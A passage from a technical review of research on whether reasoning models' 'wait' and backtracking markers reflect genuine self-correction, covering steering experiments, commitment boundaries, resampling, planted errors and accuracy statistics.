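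Researchers can also mistake a feature that detects words for one that represents reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features from sparse autoencoders, which are like crosscoders for a single model. They picked features that were much more active in reasoning text than in other text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into non-reasoning text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. For each remaining feature, they had a language model write non-reasoning text that activated it and reword reasoning text so that it no longer did. No feature passed all their tests. Troitskii and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring just before "wait" appears, but their features could still respond to an earlier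 "wait" or to the punctuation around it.

### A direction from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked further back, at the sentence before the model backtracks. Using the same distilled Llama model, they averaged the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking passage in its traces, then subtracted the average for the traces as a whole. The result is a direction along which the two sets of activations differ. They computed it once from the distilled model's activations and once from those of the base model reading the same traces. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical.

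Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither direction had this effect on the base model. The base model's direction didn't directly promote words like "wait", so it seems to represent something earlier in the computation. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant, and that training on traces taught the distilled model to backtrack in response to it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues argue more generally that reasoning models mostly use mechanisms their base models already have.

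It is less clear what the direction represents. It was present throughout the traces and predicted backtracking poorly, whereas a direction representing doubt would be expected to be prominent before a "wait" and weak elsewhere. Ward and colleagues write in an online summary that their tests of whether it represents uncertainty were inconclusive. They suggest that it is one of several signals that together lead the model to backtrack.

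Adding random noise to the activations also made "wait" somewhat more common, though much less so than adding the direction. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) similarly reports that when an important reasoning feature was blocked, the model wrote more phrases like "Wait" and "Let me think" and its response grew longer, without making progress. These results favor the instability reading, in which "wait" can be a reaction to disrupted processing in general. The word would then reflect the model's internal state without showing that the model had found an error.

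### Confidence as a cause

The best evidence that confidence affects markers comes from Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026). In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, they studied three open-weight reasoning models of 32 billion parameters, focusing on sentences in which the model proposes an answer and could plausibly stop. At each proposal, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the number the model would give. They used the average difference in activations between proposals with high and low numbers as a confidence direction.

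They then removed the added words and steered the model at the end of the proposal itself. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm".

| Model | Less confidence | More confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | +36 | −22 |
| Qwen3 32B | +42 | −22 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +40 | −34 |

The researchers obtained the confidence direction without using any examples of backtracking, yet it changed the probability of backtracking words about as much as a direction computed from backtracking itself. The backtracking direction had only a small effect on the model's reported confidence. One would expect this asymmetry if confidence were one of the causes of backtracking words. If the two directions measured the same thing, each should have affected both outcomes. When the researchers kept steering toward confidence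 after a proposed answer, the models proposed about four fewer further answers, while steering toward doubt led to about five more.

Steering shows what happens when researchers push activations along the direction, but the model may not use the direction as strongly on its own. Without steering, activations that pointed more toward confidence went with a lower probability of a backtracking word in all three models, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.68. The correlation between confidence and stopping was 0.49 for Olmo and 0.64 for Qwen3, which had both been through reinforcement learning, and zero for the distilled model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may strengthen this link, but three models are too few to tell. Models also sometimes stopped without being confident and wrote about how long they had already spent.

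These results are evidence that markers in the three models aren't purely stylistic, because a habit tied only to wording or position wouldn't depend on confidence in this way. They don't show that the model's doubts are justified. In about 87% of the traces, the model proposed only one answer, often many times, so most of its backtracking after a proposal returned to that answer.

### Voicing doubt and acting on it

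*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* uses information theory to explain why writing "wait" could matter even when a model's activations already contain a signal of doubt. It distinguishes putting uncertainty into words, which it calls epistemic verbalization, from acting on it by correcting something. On this account, doubt in the activations is "informationally inert" until the model writes something like "Wait, is that correct?" into the text it works from.

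Doubt that a model doesn't write down can still affect its later output, because the activations at earlier tokens feed into the computation of later ones. Cheng and colleagues changed the next word by altering activations alone. Some models are also designed to reason without writing anything, by updating an internal state over several steps. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that one such model settled on an answer and later switched to another in 32% of cases, and that its accuracy was higher in those cases. Its design differs from that of ordinary reasoning models, but it shows that a model can change its answer without a marker. Writing a doubt down probably makes it easier to use, much as writing down an intermediate sum does.

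The paper also contains a proof that occasional expressions of doubt are enough to remove uncertainty. Let H₀ be the initial entropy of the model's distribution over answers and η a low level to be reached. If the model expresses doubt with probability at least ρ at each step, and each expression lowers the entropy by at least δ, then

expected number of steps ≤ (H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

With four equally likely answers, H₀ is 1.39. If η is 0.1, ρ is 0.05 and δ is 0.1, the limit is about 260 steps. The proof relies mainly on the assumption that every expression of doubt reduces uncertainty, which critics of markers dispute. Entropy also falls to zero when a model becomes certain of a wrong answer, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

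The experiments are more informative. They examined solutions in which a model had gone wrong, corrected itself and reached the right answer. In four reasoning models, 22% to 35% of these corrections were proactive, meaning that the model questioned its work before any error was visible. Ordinary models rarely corrected themselves. Proactive doubt is the kind most likely to depend on an internal signal, but on average only 24% of it arose when the reasoning had gone wrong. The paper doesn't report how often the reasoning was wrong at other points, so we can't tell whether this is better than doubting at random.

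To test the effect of stated doubt, the team cut off failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models at various points and inserted a sentence such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." The models then reached the correct answer in around 15% of cases. Late in a solution, continuing without the sentence almost never worked. The sentence contained no information about the mistake, so the models must have been able to find some of their errors once prompted to look. However, the team didn't compare it with a neutral sentence, so part of the effect could come from the interruption itself.

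Suppressing expressions of doubt had the opposite effect. Blocking nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", lowered the scores of two R1-distilled models by around 10%, although the models sometimes expressed doubt in other words. In another experiment, the team told models to reason without expressing uncertainty, then trained them on 800 of their own correct solutions in this style. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model fell from 24 correct answers to 13, and the 7-billion-parameter one from 15 to 9. A model trained to leave out its doubts probably also learns to skip the checks that would have followed, so this experiment can't separate the effect of voicing doubt from the effect of acting on it.

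## Whether the text after a marker changes the final answer

A model can write "wait", check its work and then give the answer it would have given without the check. To tell whether this has happened, researchers use forced answering to estimate what the model would have answered at the marker. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version of this method, from before reasoning models existed. The researchers cut off a model's written reasoning after each sentence and recorded how often the model already gave the same answer as with the full text.

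### Finding the commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied this method to three open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME), a set of logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond. The researchers followed these steps for each trace:

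1. Cut the trace after sentence i and insert the tag that ends the reasoning.
2. Add "Therefore, the final answer is" and have the model complete the sentence with its most likely answer.
3. Record the model's confidence, pᵢ, which is based on the probability of the answer's first token.
4. Repeat for every i, from 0 (no trace at all) to the full trace.

The commitment boundary is the sentence at which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest. In this invented example, it is sentence 3:

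| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence pᵢ | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rise from the previous sentence | – | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 |

Many real traces have a jump like this. On MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence in a gpt-oss-20b trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually took the model from no clear answer to its final one. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its values with no trace and with the full trace. Depending on the question set, Gemma 4 often reached this boundary after only 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

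Text after the boundary doesn't change the answer partly because of how the boundary is defined. If a late "wait" had led the model to a new final answer, the largest rise would normally have come after that "wait", and so would the boundary. How early the boundary comes and how much checking follows it are more informative results.

These percentages also depend on which traces the study included. Scalena and colleagues kept a trace only if the reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5, and they dropped questions that the model could answer correctly without a trace. These rules exclude the easiest questions, where all the markers would come after the answer was available, and traces that ended with low confidence, including any in which a late "wait" had lowered it. The researchers also discarded traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one,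 as 420 and 49 can. That removed about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma 4's AIME traces.

Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty determined how much of a trace was performative, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. Scalena and colleagues had already filtered out questions that a model could answer from memory, which may partly explain the disagreement, because such questions made up much of the difference between the easy and hard sets in the earlier study.

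### Markers on both sides of the boundary

Scalena and colleagues also counted the sentences that had a word such as "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among their first three words. These sentences were about as common after the answer had settled as before, and no word's frequency changed in the same direction in all three models. If markers are spread evenly through a trace, Gemma 4 writes roughly four-fifths of them after its answer has settled, and gpt-oss-20b writes between a third and a little over half. A reader therefore can't tell from a "wait" alone whether the answer has settled.

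Before the boundary, the forced answer often changes. Scalena and colleagues call an answer a mid-guess if it differs from the final answer and the model's confidence is above the midpoint described earlier (0.55 in the invented example). gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces averaged 688 tokens with a mid-guess and 306 without one. Separate runs on the same question tended to produce the same mid-guesses. The median overlap was 0.71, meaning that 71% of the distinct guesses in a pair of runs appeared in both. The model thus seems to reach and then abandon particular answers that the problem suggests, although the study doesn't establish whether it usually writes a marker when it abandons one.

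Scalena and colleagues also tested the boundary by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 in either direction, then forcing the model to answer. The table shows how often it still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two alterations were not tested under the same conditions. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so no later check could correct the error. When they altered the later numbers, they left the earlier working intact. The test therefore confirms that the model uses the working before the boundary, but it can't show that later checks are useless.

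The 72% figure also means that altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. The model evidently still uses this part of the trace when it answers, perhaps because it often restates the result there. Mistakes in this text can therefore make a correct answer wrong, even when the text would otherwise have left it unchanged.

### "Wait" before and after the jump

*Oops, Wait* sorts individual uses of the word by a similar method. The researchers cut traces at successive points and calculated the probability of the correct answer digit by digit. For an answer of 204, this is the probability of 2, times the probability of 0 after 2, times the probability of 4 after 20. They then found the point where the average probability over the next four steps most exceeded the average over the previous four. In traces that reached the correct answer, the probability consistently jumped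 at that point.

A "wait" before the jump counts as a "rethink" and one after it as a "recall". Rethinks include "Wait, but in this case" and "Wait, that's interesting", while a typical recall is "Wait, but let me double-check". The labels depend only on position, so a "rethink" may not have contributed to the jump.

The researchers compared two 32-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5. s1.1-32B was trained on about 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on about 800,000 examples. On questions they answered correctly, the two models wrote similar numbers of recalls, but s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks. Rethinks from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were about four times as likely to come shortly before a large rise in the probability of the correct answer (more than 80 percentage points within 384 tokens). On questions the models got wrong, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote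 "wait" more often than s1.1-32B.

A thousand examples were apparently enough to teach s1.1-32B to write "wait", but not to write it where progress was most likely to follow. This supports the learned-style reading for s1.1-32B more than for the other model. A model that writes more rethinks per jump will have a lower success rate for each one, which would account for a factor of about 1.5 in the fourfold gap. A model that is better at mathematics would also make more progress after any word, and the researchers did not compare "wait" with other paragraph openers. They describe their results as correlations and say that finding out what a particular "wait" does would require altering it.

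### The effect of a single sentence

Forced answering can make the wrong sentence look responsible for a change in the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) discusses the problem of how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 becomes 0110, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. At sentence 13, the model starts converting the number to decimal instead. It eventually gets 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, and then works out why its first answer was wrong.

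Sentence 13 made the model much more likely to reach 19, but forced answering didn't show its importance. When the researchers interrupted the model, it hadn't done the conversion yet, so it couldn't give the new answer. The sentence helped by starting that calculation, and the same could be true of many uses of "wait".

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue. At each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that included the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new one in its place. They ignored replacements that were too similar in meaning to the original, then compared the final answers using

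importance = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the share of continuations that reach a given answer without the sentence, q is the share that reach it with the sentence, and the sum covers all the answers. Suppose 30% of continuations reach 19 without the sentence, 80% reach 19 with it, and the rest reach 20 in both cases. The importance is then 0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. The importance would be zero if the sentence made no difference.

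The most important sentences were calculations under forced answering, but under resampling they were sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking sentences such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier." This is some of the best evidence that the kind of text that contains markers can redirect a solution. It comes from only 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, on ten problems that the model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

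The result is compatible with the long stretches of idle checking that Scalena and colleagues found. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems on which the model's answer often varied, and they excluded every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Their evidence therefore covers doubts that arise while the answer is still open, whereas most of Gemma 4's markers probably come later.

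Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, instead measure how much the model uses a step that is already in the trace. They alter the numbers in the step slightly, force an answer, and see how far the probability of the model's original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes:

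TTS = ½ (|change with intact context| + |change with altered context|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they aren't. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The step was hardly needed when the earlier steps were intact, but it could support the answer when they weren't. The second comparison matters for self-checks because they often repeat a result already in the trace.

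A later version of the paper covers newer open-weight models. On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Altering a step with such a low score changes the answer's probability by half a percentage point or less on average. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. In one example, a model finds that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, then writes "Wait, but let me compute 10√2−10 more accurately" and gets 4.14 again. Every step of that check scored below 0.005.

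Most decorative steps were ordinary intermediate calculations, so low scores are not specific to self-checks. Like forced answering, the score requires the model to answer right after the step, so a sentence like the one that began the decimal conversion could score near zero. For sentences without numbers, such as "Wait, that can't be right", the researchers deleted the sentence rather than altering it, which also measures only its immediate effect.

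Another experiment gives a clearer example of a check that fails. Zhao and colleagues placed correct but low-scoring self-checks after working that contained altered numbers, then selected cases where the model still followed the faulty working and gave a wrong answer. Steering the model to make more use of the check recovered the right answer in at most about 51% of these cases. The checks therefore contained information that the model could have used but did not.

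### Checks that find nothing wrong

DeepSeek-R1's repeated checks of the robe problem could not have improved an answer that was already right. The measures above would give such checks a low score whether or not they were careful. To find out whether the model is checking carefully, researchers have to put a mistake in the trace and see whether the model catches it.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, then introduced one error, such as changing a number or replacing multiplication with division, and the original model continued as if it had written the error itself. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with and without the error. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and QwQ-32B-Preview and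 R1 are the two reasoning models.

| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
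| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

R1 lost only 7 points on the school problems and 2 on MATH-500, so it must have recovered from most of the errors. If its checks were only a verbal habit, the planted errors should have lowered its scores much more. But R1 is also by far the largest of the seven models, so its reasoning training may not be the only reason it recovered. Its long traces also give it more room to recover, whereas 100 tokens may be a large part of an instruction-tuned model's solution to a school problem.

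Instruction-tuned models also sometimes corrected themselves openly. In a problem about a 30% discount, an altered solution by Qwen 2.5 used 50% and reached a cost of $50. The model then wrote, "However, the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%," and started again. Silver and colleagues also found "Wait" and "Hold on" in some of these models' corrections, which suggests that reasoning training strengthens an ability that instruction-tuned models already have.

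Other corrections had no marker. In one problem, Gemma 2 had to add two people's weights, 125 and 498 pounds, but the altered text subtracted one from the other. The model continued with "= 623 pounds", the correct sum, without pointing out the mistake.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, planting errors at five points in a trace, from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way through. They also inserted random characters, unrelated paragraphs from Wikipedia and correct steps written by another model. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve, and on smaller sets of science and logic problems. They then generated eight continuations and counted the model as robust if at least five reached the right answer.

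The models nearly always recovered, although the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so less reliably. Early changes did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps, separated by some of the models' own reasoning.

One problem asks for a two-digit number that satisfies this condition: putting a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The equation is 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64. A 14-billion-parameter distilled model responded differently to three insertions:

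| Inserted text | How the model continued |
|---|---|
| A false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9 | "Wait, no, that's not quite right." |
| A passage about the abolition of slavery | "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" |
| A correct statement that the new number is 500 plus the original | "Wait, actually, that's correct" |

In the last case, the check changed nothing because there was nothing to correct. The same model rejected the false rule, so at least some of its confirming checks seem able to catch a mistake.

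von Recum and colleagues tested this pattern with a judge model that labeled the 20 sentences after each insertion. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share rose sharply after errors and irrelevant text, rose less after harmless changes, and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was only slightly higher in traces that went on to reach the right answer. Doubt therefore responds to what is in the trace, but expressing it doesn't guarantee a recovery.

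The model could also be reacting to unfamiliar text. Random characters and Wikipedia paragraphs trigger doubt even though they contain no mathematical error, and even a correct step from another model could prompt a "wait". A model's own mistakes are different because they are continuations to which it assigned a high probability. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may be easier to fix for this reason. Many of the planted errors also contradicted a number in the question, which was still in the model's input.

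Another reason late errors are a weak test is that a correct trace will often already contain the answer nine-tenths of the way through, so the model can recover by ignoring the inserted step. Someone who sees only the final score might mistake this for a successful check.

Von Recum and colleagues tested error detection directly by giving models worked solutions and asking them to find the first wrong step. The models included two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to write reasoning traces and one instruction-tuned. The reasoning version's advantage depended heavily on the task. It scored 76.4% on multi-step arithmetic, against 76.0% for the instruction-tuned version, but 50.8% against 2.8% on sorting words.

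The planted-error studies, together with the resampling results, are good evidence that checking can change the answer in these open-weight models. They also make it harder to dismiss checks after the commitment boundary as empty. But no experiment here both located the boundary and planted a natural error just before a late check, so we don't yet know how many of those late checks would catch a real mistake.

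### When the experiment changes the trace

Cutting or editing a reasoning trace can change the behavior that researchers want to measure. This problem is nicknamed "Schrödinger's CoT" (CoT is short for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace), after the imaginary cat whose state isn't settled until someone looks.

Forced answering adds a phrase that makes the model answer immediately. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the model might otherwise have gone on considering alternatives, so the boundary marks the answer it would give when forced. Koh and colleagues found that some models resume reasoning after software closes their traces early, which suggests that a forced answer can differ from the one they would reach if left to stop on their own. The later text may also have uses that forced answering can't detect, such as helping with a user's follow-up question.

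*LIFT* (2025) notes that editing a trace can introduce an unnatural or inconsistent step that can distort the later steps and the answer, a problem that cutting the trace avoids. In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, QwQ-32B-Preview continued openings that contained planted errors. It solved 66.4% of the altered school problems when the opening was its own, but only 24.0% when a Llama model had written it. The researchers suggest that the Llama model's style made QwQ less likely to start its usual self-checking.

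Even an edit that preserves the meaning of a reasoning trace can change the final answer. von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the first part of a trace, then let the original model continue. The paraphrases removed many expressions of doubt, and only 7.6% of the original model's next sentences expressed doubt, about half the normal rate. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change they tested, including planted errors. Three distilled models wrote traces about 60% shorter, while two other models wrote much longer ones.

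In Bogdan and colleagues' resampling, the model writes every sentence itself, so no text is inserted. The method measures a sentence's typical effect across many possible continuations, which may differ from its effect in the original trace. It also takes a lot of compute. The average trace had 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each one requires more than 14,000 continuations.

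## Whether answers with self-corrections are more often right

Planted errors show that a reasoning model can catch a mistake, but not how often its self-corrections help on ordinary questions. The obvious way to find out is to compare the accuracy of traces with and without a marker. This is misleading if hard questions draw more markers, because models also get hard questions wrong more often. In this invented case, a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions:

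| Right answers | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 9 of 10 (90%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Hard questions | 36 of 90 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All questions | 45 of 100 (45%) | 83 of 100 (83%) |

Traces with "wait" are as accurate as those without it on easy questions and twice as accurate on hard ones. Pooling the questions makes "wait" look harmful because most of the traces with it were on hard questions, an example of Simpson's paradox.

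Researchers can remove the effect of difficulty by having a model try each question many times and comparing its attempts at the same question. However, some attempts go wrong early, and a model that notices its mistakes will write "wait" more often in those. Suppose a model tries one question 100 times and makes an early mistake in 40 attempts:

| Right answers | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
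| Early mistake | 15 of 30 (50%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| No early mistake | 9 of 10 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| All attempts | 24 of 40 (60%) | 46 of 60 (77%) |

Here "wait" helps a great deal after a mistake and never hurts, but attempts that contain it do worse overall because it appears more often after mistakes. People who take medicine are less healthy than people who don't for much the same reason. So a finding that answers with self-corrections are less often right is weak evidence that self-correction does harm. A finding that they are more often right is more convincing evidence that it helps, because early mistakes push the comparison the other way.

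### Changes of approach in small models

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared over a million traces from two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model. They saved checkpoints during reinforcement learning and had each checkpoint try the same questions eight times at each of four temperatures. All three models solved mathematics problems from MATH-500. The smallest also tried cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them. By their strict definition, which requires a judge model to confirm each change of approach, 6.31% of traces contained a shift.

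For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.57% of traces with a shift ended in a right answer, compared with 16.44% of the others. Much of this difference is Simpson's paradox. About 83% of the model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved. The results for each task are more informative:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift | Gap in points | Gap on the same problem |
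|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +10.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

The last column comes from a regression with a separate term for each problem:

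log-odds of a right answer = problem term + β · temperature + γ · shift

The coefficient γ, which the researchers converted to percentage points, measures how a shift relates to success among attempts at the same problem. In mathematics, accounting for the problem removed more than half of each gap, but all three models were still less accurate when they changed approach. The crossword result was not statistically significant, and it is unreliable because another analysis in the same paper gives a gap of −6.2 points for the same number of crossword traces.

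The remaining gap in mathematics could mean that changing approach does harm, or that models change approach when they are already in trouble, as in the second invented case. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro favor a version of the second explanation, in which shifts reflect instability, but their own entropy measurements fit it poorly. In the smallest model's mathematics traces, an increase of one standard deviation in average entropy multiplied the odds of a shift by 0.58, so shifts were less common when the model was more uncertain. In crosswords, the same increase roughly doubled the odds.

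The researchers set a numerical threshold for each of the three conditions in their narrower definition of an "aha moment". For a given problem and a checkpoint k, the conditions are:

1. P(right) < δ₁ at every earlier checkpoint
2. P(shift) < δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint
3. P(right, given a shift) − P(right) > δ₃ at checkpoint k

All three thresholds defaulted to 0.125. With eight attempts per checkpoint, the first two conditions allow no right answers and no shifts at any earlier checkpoint. Suppose the model then solves the problem in 2 of 8 attempts, and 1 of the 2 attempts with a shift is right. The difference is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is large enough, though the researchers also required it to pass a statistical test. Their detector found such moments in 1.79% of samples. This definition describes a breakthrough during training. A finished model that corrects a slip in a problem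 it can often solve would never meet the definition, so we can learn little about everyday self-correction from the low figure.

These models had also received little training in reasoning. The smallest one's accuracy on mathematics rose only from 31% to 35%, and Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning almost never makes Qwen2.5 models start writing "wait". The mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens, so a model that changed its approach halfway through had few tokens left to finish. The crossword prompt included an instruction to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so the models may have written some of those markers just because of this instruction.

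### Two different rates for DeepSeek-R1

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also applied their detector to DeepSeek-R1, and two tables give very different rates. On MATH-500 at a temperature of zero, one lists 3 shifts in 500 traces (0.6%), and the other lists 188 in 4,000 (4.7%). The first comes from an earlier version of the experiment, with one trace per problem, and the second from a revised version with eight.

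The larger sample doesn't explain the higher rate. If 4.7% were correct, a sample of 500 should contain about 23 shifts rather than 3. Both versions describe the same detector, so something else must have changed, perhaps how the researchers ran the model or the judge. The revised figure comes from far more data, but the disagreement is a reason to treat both figures with caution.

Even 4.7% seems low for a model known for reconsidering. One likely reason is that the researchers gave the judge only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, so it would miss later shifts in long ones. R1 also solved only about 54% of the problems in this test, whereas Silver and colleagues measured 91.9% on MATH-500 when they planted no errors. The token limit or the strict matching of answers may have lowered R1's score. In the revised test, R1's mathematics traces with a shift were right 17% to 25% of the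 time, and those without one were right 53% to 56% of the time, but this comparison doesn't control for which problem R1 was solving.

### A forced second attempt

The researchers then gave each model the problem again after its first attempt, adding the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." For the smallest model, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt changed 50,574 wrong answers to right ones and 23,500 right answers to wrong ones.

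Dividing these counts by the number of wrong and right first answers gives the repair and spoilage rates from the earlier calculation about checking:

| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 34% | 17% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 22% | 37% | −4.2 |

The smallest model was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy rose only because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. At the same two rates, a model that started above 50% would lose accuracy. Llama lost accuracy because it changed right answers to wrong ones much more often than it corrected wrong ones. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the researchers tested it on a much smaller set of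 attempts.

On crosswords, the smallest model corrected 7% of its wrong answers and changed 62% of its right ones to wrong ones. Because about 90% of its first answers were wrong, it still gained 0.45 points overall. The second attempt seems to have been largely another guess.

The cue helped more when the first attempt had high entropy. With each of three differently worded cues, tested on the smallest model's mathematics problems, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a right second answer by 2.2 to 2.5, after adjusting for the problem and for whether the first answer was right. This suggests that a second attempt is most useful when the model is uncertain. All three cues were requests to reconsider, and the second attempt came with a new allowance of tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the request from the effects of trying again and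 having more tokens.

### Self-correction in trained reasoning models

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found a positive link between self-correction and accuracy. They examined 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The six sets of questions covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and half of them included images. GPT-4o read each trace and labeled nine behaviors, along with several kinds of failure. The researchers defined the Behavioral Lift of a behavior b as

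Lift(b) = P(right, given b) − P(right, given no b)

On the text questions, 71.3% of traces with self-correction ended in a right answer, compared with 58.9% of those without it, a lift of 12.4 percentage points. The table compares self-correction with three other behaviors. Its ranges cover the six sets of questions, and most of the "other models" are instruction-tuned.

| Behavior | Traces from reasoning models | Traces from other models | Lift, text | Lift, images |
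|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Admitting uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | −16.1 |
| Calibrated confidence | 18–66% | 25–68% | +79.6 | +72.2 |

Reasoning models showed the first three behaviors much more often than other models did, but those behaviors had the weakest links to accuracy. Length explained only part of the difference in frequency. The same difference appeared between two versions of OLMo-3 before any reinforcement learning, one trained to imitate reasoning traces and the other to imitate ordinary answers. Self-correction occurred in 34.5% of traces from the first version and 1.0% from the second, which fits the evidence that models learn to self-correct by imitation.

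The very high lift for calibrated confidence is less impressive because the judge saw the correct answer. A judge that has seen the correct answer will naturally treat a confident argument for a wrong one as overconfident, and only 0.6% of wrong text traces received the calibrated-confidence label. Nyandwi and colleagues note that the judge also rarely applied the label to lucky guesses, so it reflects more than whether the answer was right. Even so, the label is closer to an assessment of the whole trace than to a habit a model could adopt.

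Searching for "wait" finds both self-corrections, such as "Wait, that should be 12," and admissions of uncertainty, such as "Wait, I'm not sure." In these pooled results, the two correlate with accuracy in opposite directions, so it makes sense to count them separately.

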